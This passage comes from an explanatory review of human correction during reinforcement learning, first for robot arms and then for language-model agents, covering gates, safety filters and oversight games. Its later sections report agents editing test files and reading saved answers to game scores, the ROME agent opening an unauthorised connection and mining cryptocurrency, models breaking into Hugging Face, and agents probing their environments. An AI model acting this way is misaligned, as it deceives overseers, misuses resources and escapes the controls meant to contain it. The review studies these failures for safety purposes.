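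| Task | After demonstrations | After the first rounds | Best later version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pencil pouch | 36% | 60% | 92% |
| Paper bag | 44% | 78% | 88% |
| Snack bag | 12% | 22% | 38% |

The first phase lasted three rounds, and HABC did better than the other methods with the same amount of training. The last column shows results after further training, when HABC also began weighting the person's corrections. Fang and colleagues tested each version 50 times and reported the best one. Picking the best of several noisy results makes the figures somewhat too high. With 50 trials, the 38% is consistent with a true rate between about 26% and 52%.

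None of the comparisons changed only the rule for assigning credit. The versions of HABC that beat earlier methods also used different weights, so the experiments can't show how much the credit rule contributed. The credit rule also depends on accurate records of when the person was in control.

### Replacing the person with one demonstration

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, removed the human corrector altogether. Their system, AutoSERL, compares the robot's position with a recording of one successful demonstration, and intervenes in two cases:

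- If the robot is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point on a moving section of the demonstrated path, the software steers it back to within 5 millimetres. It skips this correction if that point lies behind the robot.
- If the robot has made almost no progress for 20 steps while working near the object, the software moves it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration.

Steps taken by the robot and by the software both become training data, and corrections go into the demonstration store, as in HIL-SERL. Once the robot completes an attempt with fewer than ten interventions, the software turns interventions off for the rest of training. Interventions can therefore end completely, unlike under a percentile threshold such as AIM's, which always selects some states.

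Liu and colleagues tested AutoSERL on six tasks: inserting a plug and a USB connector, hanging up three objects, and opening a drawer. After 8 to 45 minutes of training per task, the robot succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each task with interventions disabled. HIL-SERL took longer to reach a perfect score on the three hanging tasks (for example, 70 minutes rather than 35 for hanging up a spoon), the same time on the plug and drawer tasks, and 2 minutes less on the USB connector. These tests always started from the same arrangement, so they required less flexibility than the original HIL-SERL experiments. AutoSERL did learn to insert a plug from varied starting positions, but only with interventions left on throughout training.

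Its thresholds had to be moderate. On the plug task, intervening when the robot was half a centimetre from the demonstrated path left it too little room to explore, while waiting until it was 4 centimetres away gave it too little guidance. Leaving the interventions on for too long also hurt performance, which on the drawer task peaked after about 19,500 steps and then fell, apparently because the robot came to rely on the corrections. Turning them off once the robot succeeded with fewer than 50 interventions, rather than fewer than 10, ended them too soon.

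When Liu and colleagues kept the steering but removed the recovery routine, the robot did worse than it did with no interventions. The steering sometimes led it into awkward positions close to failure, and it then had to get out of them on its own.

### How much human work is left

Besides the one demonstration, AutoSERL needed a person to judge whether each attempt succeeded. The other studies measure human effort in different ways, which makes them hard to compare.

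| System | Human work reported | Trials in final tests | Interventions in final tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HIL-SERL | Usually 20 to 30 demonstrations, then supervision during 1 to 6 hours of training | 100 per task | Not specified |
| UniIntervene | Control of 14.6% of training steps | 20 per task | Not specified |
| OHP-RL | Intervention rates in graphs | Not specified | Off |
| HABC | 200 demonstrations per task and takeovers in about half of failing attempts | 50 per version | Not specified |
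| AutoSERL | One demonstration and a judgement of each attempt | 50 per task | Off |

Going roughly by the HABC figures, a success rate of 36% means about 64 of the first 100 pencil pouch attempts would fail, so the operator would take over about 32 times. Takeovers should become less frequent in later rounds as the robot improves.

In *Harnessing human expertise for high-precision robotic assembly in industrialized construction*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a robot in simulation to fit a window into an opening with 2 millimetres to spare on each side. An installer controlled the robot for a total of 12 to 15 minutes, or 7% to 8% of the three hours of training. After training, the robot succeeded every time by itself. However, someone who has to step in at the right moment must also watch the rest of the training, so it may have required closer to three hours of the installer's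 attention.

At UniIntervene's average rates, an hour of robot movement would require about 9 minutes of human control instead of 21. But if the operator still has to watch for unsafe movements, the system makes the job easier but doesn't free them to do something else.

### What the success rates leave out

These studies mostly measure how often and how fast a robot completes its task. None of the five main studies reports a count of collisions, excessive forces or damaged parts, and even 100 trials would be too few to rule out rare accidents. Luo and colleagues report that the computer their robot assembled started up, and that training didn't damage its delicate components. Mo and colleagues show that their robot learned to press the bell from above, while one trained without preferences tended to move sideways near the bell, which could knock it over. They don't report how often either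 robot knocked it over.

The equipment itself prevents much of the harm. In HIL-SERL, the policy chooses a target position, and a controller pulls the arm towards it like a spring. If the target were 10 centimetres inside a solid table and the spring's stiffness were 1,000 newtons per metre, the arm would press on the table with 100 newtons, roughly the weight of a 10-kilogram object. The controller prevents this by limiting the distance it uses to calculate the force. With a limit of 1 centimetre, the spring force could never exceed 10 newtons. The damping force, which slows the arm's motion, is also limited.

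The force limit works much like a permanent safety filter. It stays on after the operator stops intervening, so a successful final test doesn't show that the policy would be safe without it. None of the five studies reports whether someone stood ready to press an emergency stop. The demonstrations of the humanoid climbing stairs with its safety filter off tested more directly whether a policy is safe on its own, but they didn't include a failure rate.

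Final tests without interventions are important because training scores can include successes that the person made possible. Luo and colleagues suspect that this inflated HG-DAgger's training scores. *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares a newer method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks and includes separate tests of the finished policies without human intervention.

The operators were probably few and skilled, and none of the five studies compares experts with beginners. A beginner might notice trouble later than an expert or make the long takeovers that destabilise HIL-SERL. The workspaces were also small and orderly. Luo and colleagues didn't test their robots in unstructured environments, where a person might reach into a robot's path.

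## Language-model agents corrected during training

A language-model agent acts by writing text, which includes reasoning and commands that run a program, edit a file or send a message. Software carries out each command and returns the result, which the model reads before writing the next one. During online reinforcement learning, the agent tries commands whose effects it can't foresee, much as the robot arms tried movements.

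### Learning from a batch of attempts

*Let It Flow* (2025), by an Alibaba-affiliated team, divides this kind of training into three repeating stages. In the first, called rollout, the model attempts some tasks. Software then scores each attempt, for example by running tests on the model's code. Finally, the learning algorithm updates the model so that the steps in high-scoring attempts become more likely.

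One widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. It gives each attempt the weight

A = (score − average score) / (standard deviation of the scores)

Suppose the agent attempts a task eight times. Two attempts succeed and score 1, and the other six score 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success gets a weight of 1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If all eight fail, every weight is 0 and the model learns nothing from the task.

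The model explores because it draws each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so eight attempts at one task soon diverge. A few different tokens can turn a command that lists files into one that deletes them.

Agents also find flaws in the scoring as they explore. *LEGO-RL* (2026) reports that coding agents took shortcuts before their developers added defences. The agents read the project's saved history, where they could find the answer, in 4.6% to 20.5% of cases, and edited the test files in 2.4% to 19.4%.

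These shortcuts spoil the training but do no harm elsewhere. To contain other effects, developers run each attempt in a sandbox, a disposable, isolated environment. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, rules out training on a live system because the agent might repeat an irreversible action thousands of times overnight. But a sandbox still runs on real processors and often has some network access. If its boundary has a gap, a command can have effects outside it.

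### The ROME incident

While an Alibaba team was training an agent called ROME, the company's cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. Some of the traffic consisted of attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals and in several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with the training logs, it found that the alerts matched episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer and had mined cryptocurrency on processors meant for training. Neither action was requested in any task or helped to complete one.

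All this came to light during the rollout stage, and the first sign was the firewall's alerts rather than anything in the training curves.

In response, the team built training tasks with hidden security pitfalls, such as a coding task that nudges the agent towards changing protected system files. For later training, they paired these tasks with example solutions that avoid the pitfalls. This could make dangerous attempts rarer, but it doesn't fix gaps in a sandbox. The team's sandbox software separately restricts what each agent can reach over the network.

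Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) brought the incident to a wider public in March 2026. The headline suggests more intent than the evidence supports. The logs show that the agent issued the commands, and the repetition makes a one-off unlikely. But mining earned no task reward, so it is unclear why training would have favoured it. The commands may have appeared in attempts that succeeded for other reasons, because an algorithm that gives a whole attempt one score also reinforces its irrelevant steps. ROME's algorithm assigned credit to smaller chunks of each attempt, which should reduce this problem but may not remove it.

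OpenAI has more direct evidence about the role of training. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to complete cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's investigation found that training may have inadvertently reinforced some of the behaviour behind the breach. In one training run, agents increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

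Such probing may be fairly common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports it in 25 training environments. In one of them, a hacking exercise, it occurred in 23 of 146 sessions, and the agents' attempts to interfere with the platform mostly ended their own sessions.

### Correcting an agent that always fails

Developers can also intervene during an attempt, though so far they have often done so to help the agent succeed rather than to prevent harm. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout-Time Intervention*, address the case in which all eight attempts at a task fail, leaving GRPO with no learning signal. They noticed that agents often fail because of one early mistake in a task they could otherwise have completed.

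Their method, RTI, steps in only after all eight attempts have failed. The agent then makes another attempt, and the same model plays three further roles at each step:

- The Validator, which can see the grading criteria, checks whether the agent's proposed step would derail the task.
- If it would, the Corrector rewrites the step, changing as little as possible.
- The Verifier rejects the rewrite if it reveals anything the agent could not have known from the conversation so far.

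In one example, the agent works for a phone company, and a customer in France can't send picture messages. The agent tries to run a network check on the customer's phone, which only the customer can do. The Corrector keeps the network check but has the agent ask the customer to run it. In another example, the Corrector calls the customer John, although he has never given his name, and the Verifier rejects the rewrite.

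If the corrected attempt succeeds, it replaces one of the eight failures. The group then has one success with a weight of 2.65 and seven failures with a weight of −0.38 each, so the model can learn from it.

Under this rule, interventions can nearly stop as the success rate rises. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, all eight fail 43% of the time. This falls to 6% when the chance of success is 30%, and to 0.4% when it is 50%.

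### How unusual a correction can be

Even a correct step may be hard for the model to learn from if the model would almost never have written it. RTI therefore has a gate that removes the hints, asks how likely the model would have been to write the correction without them, and discards the correction if its perplexity is too high. For a correction of T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T,

perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + … + log p_T) / T )

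If every token has a probability of 1 in 5, the perplexity is 5. A threshold of 3 requires a typical probability of at least 1 in 3, and a threshold of 20 requires only 1 in 20. Perplexity is never below 1, so a threshold of 0 rejects everything.

Because the gate averages over tokens, it can let through a correction with one very surprising token. For example, a correction with nine tokens of probability 0.9 and one of probability 0.001 has a perplexity of only 2.2. This is useful because a single token may turn a mistake into the right step.

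Chen and colleagues tried thresholds of 0, 3, 5 and 20, as well as no limit. Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, had to plan a route through three to nine places using a real map service. They measured how often it solved a test task at least once in four tries.

| Threshold | Result |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | Hardly any improvement, as with ordinary GRPO |
| 3 | Kept pace with 5 early on, then fell behind |
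| 5 | Highest final success rate |
| 20 | Worse than 5, with the most erratic learning |
| No limit | Steady improvement, but to a clearly lower level than 5 |

A strict threshold fails because it discards the corrections that hard tasks depend on. With a threshold of 0, a group of eight failures remains unchanged, so every weight is 0.

With a loose threshold, the model gets plenty of corrections but learns poorly from them. The training rule compares a token's current probability with its probability when the software generated it. If a token had a probability of 0.5 with the hints but the model gives it only 0.001 without them, the ratio is 0.002, and the token has almost no effect on the update. Chen and colleagues add that learning from very unlikely tokens makes the updates noisy. The power-grid agent's learning also became unstable when it received too many outside corrections.

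However, noise can't be the whole explanation, because the run with no limit improved steadily. If unlikely corrections make learning erratic, that run should have been worse than the one with a threshold of 20. The sweep appears to have used one training run per threshold, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

Removing parts of the method gives a clearer picture. The table shows success rates on the route-planning task and on the phone-company tasks.

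| Training | Routes: one try | Phone company: one try | Phone company: four successes in four tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 35.3% | 36.8% | 10.5% |
| RTI without the Verifier | 26.0% | 38.6% | 14.9% |
| RTI without the perplexity gate | 50.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% |
| Full RTI | 57.3% | 61.4% | 31.6% |

Without the gate, the model still learned to solve many more tasks than with GRPO, but it solved them much less reliably. Without the Verifier, it did worse at route planning than with no correction, probably because it learned to rely on facts it wouldn't have at test time.

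On a set of 20 hard tasks, a 9-billion-parameter model learned more from its own corrections than from those of a 397-billion-parameter model. The larger model's corrections were less like the smaller model's own writing.

RTI would make a poor safety gate, because it acts only after eight unprotected attempts have failed. But some of the Validator's rules resemble safety rules, such as the one requiring an airline agent to get an explicit "yes" from the customer before changing a booking. A developer could apply such rules from the first attempt, but a perplexity gate might then discard the correction an unsafe agent most needs, because that agent would be unlikely to write it.

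### Learning when to ask and when to check

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) adds a control layer to an existing agent that no longer learns. The layer and a separate overseer both learn when to intervene. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the layer decides whether to go ahead ("play") or ask for help. At the same time, the overseer decides whether to trust the agent or check the action. The overseer can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the layer asks and the overseer checks. If the layer doesn't ask, the action goes through even if the overseer chose to check.

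The guarantee concerns a switch from asking to acting alone in one state, while the overseer's policy stays the same. If the switch benefits the agent, it can't leave the human worse off. This requires two conditions. The first is that the interaction is a Markov potential game, which means that the two players' expected returns have the form

agent's return = Φ + U_agent

human's return = Φ + U_human

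Both players share Φ. The agent's choices can't affect U_agent, and the human's choices can't affect U_human. The second condition is that U_human doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, so the human gets no separate benefit from being consulted.

Suppose acting alone raises the agent's return by 2. U_agent doesn't change, so Φ must rise by 2. U_human doesn't fall, so the human's return rises by at least 2.

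Designers can meet both conditions by giving the two players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for checking. But the theorem is then almost true by definition, and it protects people only from harms that the reward penalises. It would not rule out cryptocurrency mining, for example, if nobody had thought to penalise it.

The guarantee weakens quickly when the rewards differ. If each player's reward can differ from a shared reward by up to κ per step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's return by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), which is 40 points when κ = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

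### How far the simulated tasks support it

Overman and Bayati tested the idea on 144 simulated tasks in which an assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. In one, a user asks the assistant to let party guests in through a smart lock from 8 p.m. but doesn't say when their access should end. Each task has about ten states, two or three of them risky. Acting alone in a risky state usually brings a large penalty, while asking and checking each subtract 3 points. In the smart-lock task, always acting alone scores an average of −32 points, always asking and checking scores about −18, and doing so only in the two risky states scores about +21.

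One copy of a 30-billion-parameter language model acted as the agent's control layer, and another acted as the "human" overseer. Both trained on 114 of the tasks and were tested on the other 30. The table shows how their behaviour changed over ten training runs.

| | Start of training | Average after training | Range across runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent asks in risky states | About 85% | 99.4% | 97.9% to 100% |
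| Overseer checks in risky states | About 85% | 99.8% | 98% to 100% |
| Agent asks in safe states | 40% to 50% | 3.9% | 0% to 19.3% |
| Overseer checks in safe states | 40% to 50% | 2.7% | 0% to 7% |

The biggest change was that both models stopped intervening needlessly. They were cautious at the start, partly because their instructions told them to ask or check when a task was ambiguous or risky. Agents varied widely in how often they asked in safe states, so some remained much more of a burden than others.

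At these average rates, about 16 risky decisions would still go unchecked in 1,000 tasks with two risky states each, if the two models' lapses are independent. At the simulation's failure rates, between 11 and 15 of those decisions would cause harm.

Real tasks would also be harder. The description of the smart-lock state states that the user gave no end time, so the agent didn't have to notice the omission itself. The simulation assumes that a check always prevents the harm, whereas a tired person might approve the wrong guest list. The results therefore show that two models can learn to coordinate when the risks are fairly visible, but they provide little evidence about human overseers.

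*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) compares several ways of training small agents to use tools. None of the trained agents learned to ask which contact the user meant when a new task left this unclear.

### Why robot gates don't carry over directly

A robot's safety filter can choose the safe movement closest to the one the robot proposed, because the distance between movements can be measured. Commands have no such natural measure, and a command that deletes a temporary folder may differ by only one word from one that deletes the only copy of someone's photographs. Perplexity measures how unusual a command is for the model, not how harmful it is. If a model had learned to mine cryptocurrency, the commands for doing so would have low perplexity.

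Harm is also harder to define for language-model agents than for robots. The controller in HIL-SERL could limit a robot arm's force without information about its task. But sending a file may be required in one task and a serious leak in another, so the gate's decision has to depend on context. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained a language model to judge each command from the interaction history before it runs. The model's feedback to the agents reduced harmful tool use by 65% on average, which still leaves about a third of the harmful actions.

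The number of attempts makes such misses more serious. ROME's sandbox software can run tens of thousands of environments at once. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a test of the Chinese company DeepSeek's training infrastructure with a burst of 8,192 sandboxes on ten machines. If the agent in each sandbox issued one command every ten seconds and a person needed five seconds to check each command, checking them all would take about 4,100 people working without a break. Under the labour formula from the Atari experiments, human review at this scale is unlikely to be practical, even with much faster judgements.

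Developers can often copy a software agent's environment, which is an advantage over working with a robot arm. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes a gate that runs a proposed action in a separate copy and checks the result before allowing the real one. For example, if the test run shows that a draft would disclose private information, the agent can revise it. This works only for effects that the copy reproduces, so a copy of a mailbox can show what an email contains but not what its recipient will do with it.

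If deleting a customer's records in a sandbox has no effect on the score, the agent has no reason to learn that it matters. *What Broke & Why* therefore recommends adding protections once an agent works on live systems, such as limits on what it can do and how often, and human confirmation of risky actions. With the robot arms, a person usually watched the training and then stepped back, whereas a language-model agent may train with nobody watching individual commands and need a person's approval only once it starts doing real work.
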